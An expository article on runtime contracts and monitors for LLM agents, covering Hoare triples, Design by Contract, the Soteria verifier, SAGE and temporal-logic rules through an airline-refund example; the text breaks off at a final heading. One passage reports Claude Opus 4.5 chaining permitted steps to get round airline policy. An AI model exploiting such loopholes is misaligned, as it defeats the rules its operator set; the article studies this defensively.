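# Runtime contracts on agent subgoals and the limits of specifying them

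## Contracts, runtime checks and agent subgoals

A runtime contract is a condition in a program that the computer tests while the program runs. A routine that sends payments might require the amount to be greater than zero. If another part of the program calls it with a negative amount, the test fails and the program stops before any money moves. Programmers have used such conditions for about fifty years.

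Since 2025, several researchers have applied runtime contracts to AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step. An agent breaks its task into subgoals, and the researchers propose checking written conditions before and after it carries out each one. How much this improves safety depends largely on how good the conditions are, and software engineers have long experience with writing such conditions for ordinary programs.

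### The Hoare triple

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a short notation for what a piece of program does. Its present form is {P} S {Q}, which means: if P is true before the program S starts, then Q will be true when S ends. (Hoare put the braces around the program instead.) P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Take two lines from an airline's refund program, where the sign := sets the variable on the left to the value on the right:

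```
refund  := paid − fee
account := account − refund
```

If the airline wants its account never to end below zero, Q is account ≥ 0. We can find the matching P by working backwards with Hoare's rule for assignments, which says that whatever must be true of a variable after an assignment must be true of the right-hand expression before it. Replacing "account" in Q with "account − refund" gives account − refund ≥ 0, which must hold before the second line. Replacing "refund" in that condition with "paid − fee" gives account − (paid − fee) ≥ 0, which must hold before the first line. This is P, and it simplifies to account ≥ paid − fee. If P holds at the start, the first line establishes the condition the second line needs, so Hoare's rule of composition joins the two lines into one triple.

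With 500 in the account, 300 paid and a fee of 50, the refund is 250 and the account ends at 250. If the passenger paid only 40, the refund is −10, the account rises to 510, and the airline has charged the passenger an extra 10 for cancelling. P was true at the start, Q was true at the end, and the triple is correct, but it omits the condition refund ≥ 0.

In his 1969 paper, Hoare works through a division routine and calls the formula about its result a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition of correctness. A triple also doesn't guarantee that the program ends. The division routine's triple holds even though the routine runs forever when the divisor is zero.

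### Design by Contract

Hoare's conditions were formulas for use in proofs. Bertrand Meyer made them part of the program text, in a form a computer can test, and called the method Design by Contract. Huisman dates the proposal to 1986 in *Design by Contract*, a set of university lecture slides. Meyer built the method into his programming language, Eiffel.

*Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) starts from a task that splits into subtasks. The programmer can write the code for a subtask in place or call another routine to do it, much as someone in Paris with an urgent parcel can deliver it themselves or pay a courier. In Meyer's example, the courier charges 100 francs to deliver a parcel of up to five kilos within four hours, and has no obligation to a client whose parcel weighs ten kilos.

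In Eiffel, the precondition goes at the top of a routine under the keyword "require", and the postcondition goes at the bottom under "ensure". Eiffel also has invariants, which apply to a whole class of objects and must hold before and after every operation on them. An example from a booking system is "no seat belongs to two reservations". This may be false in the middle of a seat swap, as long as it is true again when the swap ends.

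A false precondition is a bug in the caller, and a false postcondition is a bug in the routine. Eiffel Software, the company behind the language, also treats a false invariant as a bug in the routine. Meyer adds that a condition must either go into the precondition or be handled by the routine with an ordinary "if", never both. Repeating checks "just in case" adds code in which bugs can occur.

All this assumes that the condition itself is right. Eiffel Software's *Building bug-free O-O software*, an introduction to the method, explains contracts with a routine that adds an entry to a table of limited size. In the prose explanation, the caller must make sure that the table is not full, but the precondition in the code is count <= capacity, which a full table satisfies. It should be count < capacity. A caller can therefore pass the check with a full table, and the routine then fails whatever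 it does. Adding the entry breaks the invariant that count never exceeds capacity, and refusing to add it breaks the postcondition that count has gone up by one. The error report will point at the routine, though the mistake was the caller's.

### Proving all runs, testing one

Programmers call such conditions assertions, and the first ones were for human readers. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, traces them to a talk Alan Turing gave in 1949. Turing wanted programmers to state what is true at various points of a routine, so that a second person could check the routine piece by piece. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each connection in a flowchart. Suppose that control can only leave a command with a true proposition if it entered with one. Then, by induction on the number of commands, the proposition at the exit is true on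 every run that reaches it. Hoare moved the method from flowcharts to program text.

Testing the conditions while a program runs came later. Rosenblum (1995), in *A Practical Approach to Programming With Assertions*, recounts that several authors at a 1975 conference on reliable software described systems that derived run-time checks from assertions, including one that read annotations in a FORTRAN program and wrote the checks into the code. C has long had a simple "assert", which aborts the program when its condition is false. Eiffel made the whole contract part of the language. Each class can be set to test nothing, preconditions only (the default), preconditions and postconditions, both of those plus invariants, or everything.

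The proof of the refund triple covers every combination of account, payment and fee, whereas a test that passes with 500, 300 and 50 doesn't rule out a failure for the next passenger. Eiffel Software treats testing as the "next best thing" for lack of realistic proof tools. The same written contract can be used for both proof and testing. Barnett, Fähndrich, Leino and colleagues (2011) look back on six years of Spec#, an extension of C# whose compiler turns contracts into run-time checks while a separate verifier tries to prove that the program meets them.

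Proof in Hoare's sense is hardly possible for the language model inside an agent, because the same input can produce different outputs and nobody has axioms for what the model will write next. Leoveanu-Condrei (2025), in *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design*, keeps Hoare's triple but attaches a probability of success to it, which the software estimates from the share of recent calls that met the contract. That leaves mostly monitoring, in which a program evaluates the conditions while the agent runs. As *Bounded Loops* (2026) stresses, a monitor's verdict applies only to the run it observes, not to all runs.

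### The agent loop and the proposal

A language-model agent consists of a model, a set of tools and a loop that connects them, roughly as *AutoSpec* (2026) defines it. The user states a task in ordinary language. The model chooses a subgoal and requests a tool call to advance it, such as a database lookup or a payment. The surrounding program runs the call and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then picks the next step, and the loop repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or that it cannot continue. The trace is the ordered record of tool calls and their results.

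Meyer divided a task into subtasks much as an agent divides a goal into subgoals, but a programmer chose Meyer's subtasks and could write a contract for each one before the program ran. An agent's model generates subgoals during the run, in its own wording. The contract's conditions must therefore refer to things known in advance: the tools, the records those tools use, and the order in which certain calls may come.

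A condition of this kind is a safety predicate, a yes-or-no test of a state, an action or a sequence of actions. Under the proposal, a monitor applies the safety predicates to every subgoal the model generates and blocks any that fail. *AnovaX* (2026), a voice assistant that operates its user's computer, is a simple example. One function checks every plan the model returns and every sub-plan derived from it. It rejects the whole plan if a step uses a tool outside a list of eleven, if any of roughly thirty forbidden patterns appears in the user's words or the plan's parameters, or if the plan has more than eight steps. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) and *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) describe fuller contracts for agents.

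### An airline agent

Consider an airline's customer-service agent and a passenger who asks it to cancel a reservation and refund the money. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, work through this request with rules from the airline part of *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of test tasks for customer-service agents. In plain words, three of the rules are:

- The passenger has not flown any flight on the reservation, and the agent must confirm this before it cancels.
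- The booking is at most 24 hours old.
- The refund amount derives from the reservation record, so the agent may not invent it or take it from the passenger's message.

An orderly run takes five tool calls: the agent looks up the reservation, calculates the hours since booking, checks whether the passenger has flown any of the flights, cancels the reservation, and pays the refund. Just before the cancellation, a monitor can test whether the trace contains a check showing that no flight on the same reservation has been flown, and whether the calculated time since booking is 24 hours or less. Just before the refund, it can test where the amount came from.

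He and colleagues also give a faulty plan for the cancellation, which shows the difference between a test and a proof. The plan looks up the reservation, calculates its age, cancels if the age is 24 hours or less and otherwise refuses. It never checks whether any flights have already been flown. If the booking is 26 hours old, the plan refuses to cancel and a monitor detects no violation. A run with a booking no more than 24 hours old would reveal the fault. So would an analysis of every branch of the plan, which He and colleagues run before the agent calls any tool.

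If an agent cancels a trip that the passenger has already partly flown, Meyer's scheme puts the blame on the agent, because the agent calls the cancellation tool and the caller must satisfy the precondition. The policy text in *τ-bench* (2024), the forerunner of *τ²-Bench*, assigns responsibility the same way: "The API does not check these for the agent", where the API is the airline's booking software. But Meyer's callers were pieces of code, so a programmer could respond to a false precondition by correcting a line in the caller. A language model has no such line to correct, and it may make the same mistake on the next run.

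For this reason an agent's monitor repeats a check that is already the caller's responsibility, which Meyer advised against. *Bounded Loops* goes further. It assumes nothing about how the agent behaves, so it drops preconditions for the agent and relies on a postcondition, which a party outside the agent's control must judge. Both approaches make the check more like validating user input, which Eiffel Software says contracts were never meant to do.

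### Too weak and too strong

A specification is too weak if it accepts behaviour that its authors would reject, which leads to missed violations, and too strong if it rejects behaviour that they would accept, which leads to false alarms.

The airline rules contain both faults. The 24-hour rule is too strong on its own, because the policy in *τ-bench* also allows later cancellation if the airline has cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or travel insurance covers the reason. A monitor that checks only the 24-hour rule would block a business-class passenger who booked last week from cancelling. The refund rule is too weak, because the formal version by He and colleagues requires the amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation, and a refund of twice the fare would also meet that requirement. The three rules also don't cover where the money goes,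 although the policy in *τ²-Bench* requires refunds to go to the original payment method.

Even a short specification by an expert can accept wrong results and reject correct ones. Rosenblum's formula for a routine that sorts a list of numbers requires that the result be in order and that every number in the input also occur in the result. For the input 1, 1, 2, the formula accepts the result 1, 2, 7, because it is in order and contains both a 1 and a 2. Rosenblum's prose explanation adds that the result must not contain duplicates, which would rule out the correct answer, 1, 1, 2.

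Leoveanu-Condrei likewise warns that tight contracts make agents brittle and loose ones guarantee little. The filter in *AnovaX* has both problems. It rejects any plan that matches a forbidden pattern, and "password" is one of those patterns, so it would probably reject a user's request for a reminder to change a password. It would also accept a plan of eight permitted steps in a senseless order.

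*When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) distinguishes the expected contract, which contains the conditions that the job requires, from the implemented contract, which contains those that the code enforces. A run-time check compares the agent's behaviour with the implemented contract alone, so it cannot detect where the written conditions differ from what their author meant.

The gap can be wide even where people write the rules carefully and test agents against them for years. A Princeton page on the benchmark, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, reports known faults in the grading or specification of 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and contradictions in the policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reproduces two neighbouring rules from the airline policy. The first says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the second lets every reservation, including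 basic economy, change cabin if the flights stay the same. A human clerk can ask a supervisor whether a cabin change counts as a modification, but someone turning the two rules into a safety predicate has to decide beforehand. The monitor will then enforce that reading on every passenger, even if it is wrong.

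## How a contract on one subgoal is checked

Suppose the airline agent has read the passenger's message and proposes the subgoal of canceling reservation RES123 and refunding the money. A complete check has six steps, and each needs different information.

| Step | Question | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | None yet | The model's own wording |
| Translation | Can existing predicates express the subgoal? | A fixed vocabulary of tools, records and predicates |
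| Precondition | May the subgoal start? | The current state, or a record of it |
| Plan | Does any path through the plan break a rule? | The whole plan, the tool contracts and the rules |
| Tool call | Is this call allowed now? | The call's actual arguments and the trace so far |
| Result | Does the postcondition hold? | The tool's reply, or a fresh look at the records |

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, sorts existing systems by when they check. A check before execution can reject a plan before anything irreversible happens, but it needs the complete plan. Run-time checks work on plans the agent makes up as it goes, but they can't cover actions it hasn't generated yet. A check after the task can use the whole trace, but it comes too late to prevent harm. He and colleagues' system, Soteria, checks both before and during the run.

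### Putting the subgoal into checkable terms

Soteria relies on material prepared once for the whole airline and never tests the sentence "cancel my reservation and refund me" itself. The material consists of a contract for each tool, a set of policy rules, and a library of sub-plans. A sub-plan is a standard procedure, such as cancelling a reservation, with its own contract. The cancellation sub-plan's precondition is that the reservation ID is valid, and its postcondition is that the reservation is cancelled or, if the policy doesn't permit that, unchanged.

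The planner is a language model that writes a plan in a small formal language. For this request, it writes a top-level plan that runs the cancellation sub-plan and then the refund sub-plan, each with specific arguments: a user ID, a reservation ID, a reason, and a date. Every later test applies to these arguments, so if the passenger has two reservations and the planner picks the wrong one, the tests will check the cancellation of the wrong reservation.

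Some subgoals can't be expressed as a predicate. A passenger may ask for a connection that isn't too tiring, but no field in the airline's database records how tiring a flight is. Soteria lets a plan leave such a choice to the language model and set a condition on the answer. In an example by He and colleagues, the model must select at least one flight, and each flight it selects must have enough seats for the party. This condition is useful, but it doesn't check how tiring the flights are.

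A model may also return a formula for a goal that cannot be expressed. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, measured how often this happens. Their colleagues at a games company wrote 90 goals in ordinary English, 45 of which could not be expressed with the available predicates. Six models from 2025 translated each goal into PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems, or explained why they could not. The models were right on 92 to 96% of the goals overall, but each returned a formula for two to four of the 45 impossible ones. Balyo and colleagues had already added reasons why a goal may be inexpressible to the instructions, because an earlier version of the instructions had led to many more such errors.

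Newer models may do better, and airline requests may be easier or harder than game tests. But an error of this kind is hard to notice later because the formula is well formed, so the remaining four steps still run and may all pass.

### Plans as guarded transition systems

Soteria's planner writes each plan as a guarded transition system, a directed graph whose nodes are stages of the procedure. Each edge leads to another stage and makes at most one tool call or runs one sub-plan. An edge can have a guard, which is a yes-or-no condition on the data gathered so far, and a run may follow the edge only if the guard is true. The plan ends either at an accepting node, where the task is complete, or at a halting node, where it cannot safely continue. Soteria rejects plans with loops.

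Before the agent calls any tool, a verifier works out what must be true whenever a run reaches each node of the graph. Σ(s) denotes these conditions for a node s. At the start node, they are the plan's precondition. Along each edge, the verifier adds the guard and the postcondition of the tool that the edge calls. Where two edges lead to the same node, the verifier can assume only that the conditions from one edge or the other hold.

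Now take an edge that leaves node s under guard g and calls tool a with arguments v. If Pₐ is the tool's precondition, the verifier must prove

Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ Pₐ(v)

The known state together with the guard must imply the tool's precondition. For example, suppose the known state is refund = paid − fee, and the payment tool requires a positive amount. Without a guard, the implication does not hold, because the fee may exceed the payment. If the planner adds the guard "refund > 0", the implication holds for every payment and fee.

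The new guard causes another problem. If the refund is zero or less, the plan has no edge to follow and the run is stuck. Soteria's progress test finds such dead ends by requiring the known state to imply that at least one outgoing guard is true:

Σ(s) ⇒ g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ

The planner can fix this with a branch for refunds of zero or less. The progress test also requires that Σ(s) can be true. If a plan establishes that a booking is at most 24 hours old and then branches on "older than 24 hours", no run can reach that branch, and the verifier reports it.

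Progress here means reaching an end, and a refusal counts as one, so requiring progress doesn't prevent needless refusals. The policy rules don't prevent them either. All 24 airline rules that He and colleagues list restrict the calls an agent makes, so a run with no calls satisfies them all.

### The cancellation plan by hand

Suppose that in the faulty cancellation plan from the previous section, the lookup and cancellation tools require only a valid reservation ID, and the age calculation requires two valid times.

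| Node | Known on arrival | What happens next | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up | The ID is valid | Look up the reservation | Precondition holds |
| Check age | Also: the record belongs to this ID | Calculate hours since booking | Precondition holds |
| Check rules | Also: the age in hours | Cancel if 24 or less, refuse if more | The two guards cover every age |
| Cancel | Also: the age is 24 or less | Cancel the reservation | Precondition holds |
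| Done | Also: the reservation is cancelled | End | Flown-status rule fails |
| Refused | The age is more than 24 | End | Flown-status rule holds, as nothing was cancelled |

Every precondition holds and the plan can't get stuck. The fault appears only when the verifier checks the policy. To test the flown-status rule, the verifier keeps a log of the calls each path would make. At "Done" the log contains one cancellation and no flown-status check, so every run that gets there breaks the rule, whoever the passenger is.

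Soteria therefore rejects the plan before the agent has called any tools, and reports the failed rule to the planner. In the corrected plan, the flown-status check comes right after the lookup. The rule is satisfied only if the check shows that no flights have been flown.

In Soteria, a tool's precondition constrains only the inputs of one call, so it cannot require that the agent checked the flown status in an earlier call. Rules over whole traces can express that requirement. With contracts on single tools alone, the faulty plan in the example would have passed.

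A program called Dafny does the proofs, with a limit of ten seconds per node. If a plan fails, the planner gets up to eight more attempts, each with the error message from the previous attempt. If none passes every check, Soteria goes ahead with the plan that passed the most and leaves the remaining checks to its run-time monitor.

### Checking a sub-plan by its contract alone

When a plan runs a sub-plan, the verifier treats the sub-plan as a single tool call. It proves that the sub-plan's precondition holds and then assumes the postcondition. For the passenger's request, the parent plan needs only two branches after the cancellation. It goes on to the refund if the sub-plan ends at an accepting node, and it refuses the refund or passes the case to a person if the sub-plan halts. The flown-status check and the 24-hour rule stay inside the sub-plan, where the verifier has already checked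 them.

This makes planning much easier. He et al. compared Soteria with and without the library of sub-plans on the airline tasks, using one model, GPT-5.4-mini. With sub-plans, 65 of 68 plans passed verification within the permitted attempts, compared with 38 of 60 without. The median plan shrank from 11 nodes to 8. The remaining failures were also easier to repair because most were syntax errors. Without sub-plans, the planner tended to break the same policy rules repeatedly.

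The drawback is that contracts must state everything one sub-plan needs from another. *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (Damera, Matheu and Baras, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot whose perception system locates people accurately only while the robot turns slowly. A language model writes the robot's steering program from a requirement that covers the mission but not the turning speed. The program can meet this requirement and still turn the robot so fast that it misjudges where a worker is standing. Tests that use idealised stand-ins for the other parts will not reveal the fault, because an idealised perception system works at any speed.

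The airline has the same problem if the refund sub-plan needs the reservation record to still show the amount paid. A cancellation sub-plan could clear the record and still meet a contract that only requires the booking to be cancelled. The parent plan fails verification if the refund contract lists the amount as a precondition, because the cancellation contract doesn't guarantee that the amount stays in the record. If the refund contract omits that precondition, the parent plan passes verification and the refund goes wrong during the run.

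Damera and colleagues propose to calculate the missing requirement. They write a contract as a pair (A, G), where A is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do their part, and G is the set of behaviours the contract allows. Let (A₁, G₁) be the contract for the whole system and (A₂, G₂) the contract for the parts that already exist. The contract for the missing part is then their quotient:

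- its assumption is A₁ ∩ G₂
- its guarantee is (G₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(A₁ ∩ G₂)

So the missing part may assume that the system's surroundings behave as the system assumes and that the existing parts meet their guarantees. It must achieve the system's goal (G₁) and keep the existing parts' assumptions true (A₂). If its own assumption fails, it doesn't have to guarantee anything. This is the least demanding contract that still makes the whole system correct. In the airline example, the cancellation would also have to guarantee that the amount paid is still on record. But the calculation can only add guarantees for assumptions that someone has written down, so it wouldn't help if the refund contract left out the amount.

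### Gating each tool call

Even after a plan is checked, the language model that carries it out may depart from it, and the plan may have passed only some of the checks. Soteria therefore has a monitor between the agent and its tools. When the agent requests a call, the monitor tests the tool's precondition on the actual arguments. It then adds the call to the trace with the result left blank, and tests whether the longer trace would break a rule. If so, it blocks the call and returns the reason.

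Suppose the agent looks up RES123 and immediately tries to cancel it. The monitor finds a cancellation in the extended trace with no flown-status check before it, so it blocks the call and returns an instruction to make the check. The agent runs the check, which shows that no flights have been flown, and requests the cancellation again. This time the monitor allows it if the other rules also hold.

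He et al. offer two modes for using the plan. In the looser mode, the plan is advice, so the agent sees the remaining steps as a flowchart and may call any tool as long as the monitor finds no violation. In the stricter mode, the plan must be fully verified before it runs, and the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at its current node. If the passenger also asks about a second reservation, RES456, just before the cancellation, the looser mode permits this harmless lookup and the stricter mode blocks it.

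How a rule is enforced affects how it can fail. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* ranks three kinds of enforcement. A rule that exists only in the model's instructions fails whenever the model makes a mistake or someone's text leads the model to break it. A rule tested by code fails, according to the paper, only if the test has a bug, though a test without bugs will still give the wrong answer if its data are wrong. A rule enforced by withholding the tool can't fail, since an agent without a refund tool can't pay a refund.

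### SAGE and its household robots

*SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler gate for robots doing household tasks in a simulator. A language model splits the task into two to five subgoals and writes a list of steps for each. The gate is about 250 lines of ordinary code. It tracks five facts about the world: where the robot has arrived, what it has found, what it is holding, which containers are open and which appliances are on. Each action has a precondition and an effect on these facts.

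A plan for the subgoal "put the potato in the fridge" might have four steps: find potato, pick up potato, move to fridge, put potato in fridge. Picking up requires that the robot has found something and that its hands are empty, and both are true after the first step. After the third step, the robot is at the fridge, holding the potato. The last step requires the fridge to be open, but no step has opened it, so the gate stops there and reports the reason.

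SAGE then prompts the model to rewrite only the remaining steps of that subgoal, for example as "find fridge, open fridge, put potato in fridge". It keeps the completed steps and the later subgoals. When Bui and colleagues caused one failure in the middle of each task, every method they compared recovered. SAGE needed 1.18 model calls on average, against 2.87 to 3.71 for methods that rewrite the whole remaining plan.

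SAGE's plans have no branches, so its gate follows a single sequence of states, while Soteria's verifier must consider every path. The gate checks whether an action can work in the current state, much as a tool's precondition does, but it has no policy rules, such as an airline's rule on who may cancel.

Across 38 tasks and four models, the gate blocked 206 actions that violated a precondition under SAGE's own rules. Bui and colleagues report this count without the total number of attempted actions, so it isn't a rate. The simulator provides better evidence because it has no access to the gate's verdicts. For a planner that writes its whole plan at once with no other checks, the gate raised the share of steps the simulator accepted by 10.7 percentage points. For three planners with more structure, the gains were 1.6 to 8.1 points, and none was statistically significant.

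A step can also satisfy its precondition but still be useless. On longer tasks, with one of the smaller models, 94% of SAGE's steps met their preconditions, but 53% named an object the robot could not see. Some of these objects may have been hidden, for instance in a cupboard. But the gate computes its five facts from what each action is supposed to do, so after "find mug" it probably records the mug as found, even in a room without one. When Bui and colleagues ran SAGE on a separate benchmark with its own scoring, the gate removed redundant steps but did not change the share of tasks completed correctly.

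### When the recorded state is out of date

A precondition is a condition on the world, but the program usually checks it against a record of the world. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 150 cases using notes stored from earlier tasks. A note might say that a branch of the code is unprotected, so the agent may overwrite it. Changing one note in each case from right to wrong, with everything else kept the same, reduced the share of correct and safe outcomes from 80.7% to 38.7% and raised the share of runs with an unsafe action from zero to 42.7%.

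They built the cases around the note they changed, so the result shows how much damage one wrong note can do, not how often that happens. They also looked at 100 sessions with real users and found 40 likely chains of events in which an agent kept acting on old information despite signs that it no longer applied. A gate that reads the same notes as the agent would not help, because a note that wrongly reads "unprotected" would satisfy the precondition for overwriting.

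One remedy is to check the agent's actual environment just before the call. In *StateMirror*, Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026) examined 4,398 runs of a coding agent and found that 9,595 of its 120,801 tool calls rested on a false assumption, most often that a file or software module existed. Their program reads each proposed command, lists what must be true for it to work, and checks the list against the actual files without changing anything. In a test on 2,508 actions from several agents, 94% of the calls it flagged were faulty. Its combined score implies that it caught about 72% of the faulty calls.

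Some conditions can't be checked by observation, so a designer has to choose what to do about them. Shan and colleagues let the call through, which leads to missed violations. Peng and colleagues check what they can, ask the user about the rest, and stop if the answer is still unclear, which leads to false alarms. Letting the call through seems right for a command that fails harmlessly if a file is missing, but stopping seems better for a refund.

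Even a fresh reading can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Soteria's flown-status rule requires a check earlier in the trace but sets no time limit. If the agent checks, spends an hour discussing options with the passenger, and then cancels, the first flight may have left by then, but the monitor would still allow the cancellation.

### Testing the result

A gate on each action can also miss harm that appears only at the end. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, therefore define safety with two kinds of condition. For a plan with actions a₁ to aₙ, each action must be safe in the state just before it, and the final state sₙ must be safe as well:

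safe = c(a₁, s₀) ∧ … ∧ c(aₙ, sₙ₋₁) ∧ d(sₙ)

where c tests an action and d tests the final state. In one of their examples, a robot cooks a meal and leaves the stove on. Turning on a stove is a normal part of cooking, so the hazard shows up only in d.

Systems differ in what they do with a result that fails its check. *ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps a table of trusted facts and tests each tool's precondition against it. A result may change the table only if it meets the tool's postcondition. Otherwise the program discards it, which keeps invented or malformed results out of later reasoning. This works well for tools that only fetch information. But if a refund tool pays the money and then returns a garbled confirmation, discarding the confirmation doesn't reverse the payment. The table still shows no refund, so the precondition for a refund still holds and the agent may pay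 twice.

Soteria stops the run instead. If the cancellation tool returns a reservation whose status isn't "cancelled", the tool has broken its contract. The verifier assumed that contract at every later node, so its proof no longer applies. He et al. state that verification is sound only if each tool meets its postcondition whenever its precondition holds.

Tools often don't match their descriptions. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions of 19,200 tools with their code and found a mismatch in 9.93%. The tools came from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used open standard. A language model made the comparisons, so some verdicts will be wrong. A small share of the servers accounted for most of the mismatches. The most common fault was a description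 that claimed more than the tool could do. If an airline's cancellation tool claimed to cancel every kind of booking but did nothing for some, a postcondition on the returned status could reveal the failure.

Undeclared side effects are harder to catch. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a tool described as a weather query also stores the city in the user's history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The weather it returns is correct, and Soteria's postconditions refer to a call's inputs and outputs, so a test of the reply would pass. The contract may also start from the same faulty description, since Soteria's first drafts are based on the tools' documentation and input and output types. People review the drafts against the airline's policy, but that policy doesn't describe what the code does.

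In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe a system that checks a robot's plan while a language model is still reasoning about it. They acknowledge the general limit that any guarantee is relative to the task specification supplied. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in translating the task, omissions from the formal model, or failures of perception and physical execution.

The same limit applies to Soteria's 24-hour rule. The formula that He and colleagues list requires the booking time in the age calculation to match the reservation, but it sets no condition on the current time, which the cancellation plan receives as an argument from its parent. If the planner writes yesterday's date for the current time, a 40-hour-old booking is calculated as 16 hours old. The plan passes verification, the monitor allows the call, and the airline cancels the reservation, possibly against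 its policy.

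## Rules that span several subgoals

Suppose the passenger booked an economy ticket last week, has no insurance, and asks the airline agent to cancel the trip and refund the money. The airline's rules don't allow this, but the agent could first upgrade the ticket to business class and then cancel it. The upgrade passes its check because passengers may change the cabin on any reservation if the flights stay the same. The cancellation passes too, because business-class passengers may cancel at any time. Together, the two subgoals give the passenger a refund that the airline meant to deny.

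Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 found a similar loophole in tests on airline tasks. Basic economy passengers can't change flights, so the model upgraded the cabin and then changed the flight under the new cabin's rules. It also found it could cancel a booking and make a new one without counting either step as a modification. Anthropic describes both loopholes in a passage of the model's system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Empathy for struggling passengers seemed to drive the behaviour, and the model stopped when the policy stated that the airline wanted to prevent every path to a modification.

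Under the airline rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), a business-class ticket qualifies its holder for a compensation voucher only if it was in business class before any change. The cancellation rule requires only a business cabin, apparently when the agent cancels, so upgrading a ticket first could make it eligible for cancellation.

### Judging the whole request

One remedy is to look for harmful combinations before planning starts. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, do this with RuleGraph, which splits an instruction into small parts. A language model judges each part in the context of the whole and looks for parts that are acceptable alone but hazardous together. If someone asks a robot to switch on the oven, open its door and put the oven mitt on the counter, the first two parts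 together create a fire hazard. RuleGraph removes the smallest set of parts that ends the hazard. If it can't identify that set, it removes every part of the combination.

RuleGraph then writes a goal from the remaining parts, and the model judges whether achieving it would lead to a harmful state of the world. If so, the robot refuses before it makes any plan. Otherwise, RuleGraph makes one plan for each relevant safety rule and merges the plans step by step until a single plan satisfies all the rules.

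Taheri and colleagues tested this on 97 long instructions, most of which mixed legitimate tasks with a harmful one. RuleGraph handled 81 instructions correctly and produced no harmful plans. The best of the other methods handled 19 correctly and produced five harmful plans. RuleGraph's true rate of harmful plans could still be up to about 3%, since a rate that low could produce none in 97 instructions. When they replaced the graph with a single planning loop for all rules and kept the other checks, the system handled 65 instructions correctly and produced two harmful plans. The checks on the request and the goal therefore seem to prevent most of the harm, while the graph mainly helps the robot finish the legitimate tasks.

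The airline's monitor needs a rule about what happened earlier, because checking only the final state wouldn't help much. After a customer upgrades to business class and then cancels, the records show a cancelled business-class booking and a refund, just as they would for a customer who originally bought business class.

### Writing a rule about a trace

Agents often get the order of steps wrong. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested seven models on artificial tasks requiring 2 to 50 tool calls and scored six kinds of rule, including rules on arguments, branches and the number of calls. Every model scored lowest on the overall order of calls.

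Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli applied to programs in 1977, can express rules about order. De Giacomo and Vardi adapted it in 2013 to traces that end. A formula is true or false at each position in the trace, and the trace satisfies a rule if the rule is true at the first position. The logic adds four operators to the usual "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→):

- X p ("next") means that there is a next position and p is true there.
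- F p ("eventually") means that p is true now or at some later position.
- G p ("always") means that p is true now and at every later position.
- p U q ("until") means that q is true now or later, and p is true at every position before that.

The airline policy, which *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces, tells the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. For cancellations, the rule is

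(¬cancel U confirmed) ∨ G ¬cancel

The first half forbids cancelling until the passenger has confirmed. "Until" also requires that the passenger eventually confirms, so without the second half, a conversation in which the passenger only asks about baggage would violate the rule.

The second rule requires the agent to pay a refund after a cancellation:

G (cancel → F refund)

Under the policy in *τ²-Bench*, the money arrives within 5 to 7 business days, long after the conversation ends. A monitor can therefore check only that the agent requests the payment.

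Both formulas have a gap when a passenger has two reservations. A "yes" about RES123 also permits the cancellation of RES456, and a single refund after two cancellations satisfies the second rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* also has the first gap, because its confirmations aren't tied to particular reservations. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a richer logic that can state a rule for each object separately, so that deleting a file requires an earlier approval for that same file.

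A short formula can also mean the opposite of what was intended. In one test by Taheri and colleagues, a rival system, RoboGuard, had to prevent an oven from running with its door open. Its language model wrote G ¬switchoff(oven), which forbids the robot from turning the oven off.

### From a formula to an automaton

A program can check a rule during a run by translating the rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads the trace one event at a time. The automaton for the confirmation rule has the states "waiting", "confirmed" and "broken". It starts in "waiting" and stays there until a confirmation moves it to "confirmed" or a cancellation moves it to "broken". It never leaves either of those states. The trace satisfies the rule if the automaton ends in "waiting" or "confirmed".

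The automaton for the refund rule needs only two states, "clear" and "owing". A cancellation moves it from "clear" to "owing", and a refund moves it back. The trace satisfies the rule only if it ends in "clear". The automaton records whether a refund is due but not how many are due, so one refund can settle two cancellations.

A monitor can get the same result by rewriting the formula after each event, as Havelund et al. did in an early tool for Java programs. The rewriting uses the equation

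p U q = q ∨ (p ∧ X (p U q))

where ∧ means "and". Take p as "no cancellation" and q as "confirmed". After a lookup, p is true and q is false, so what remains for the next position is the same formula, p U q. After a confirmation, the formula becomes true. After an unconfirmed cancellation, it becomes false. In a later system by Havelund et al., an "eventually" that is still open when the trace ends counts as false, and an "always" that is still open counts as true.

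### What a monitor can enforce

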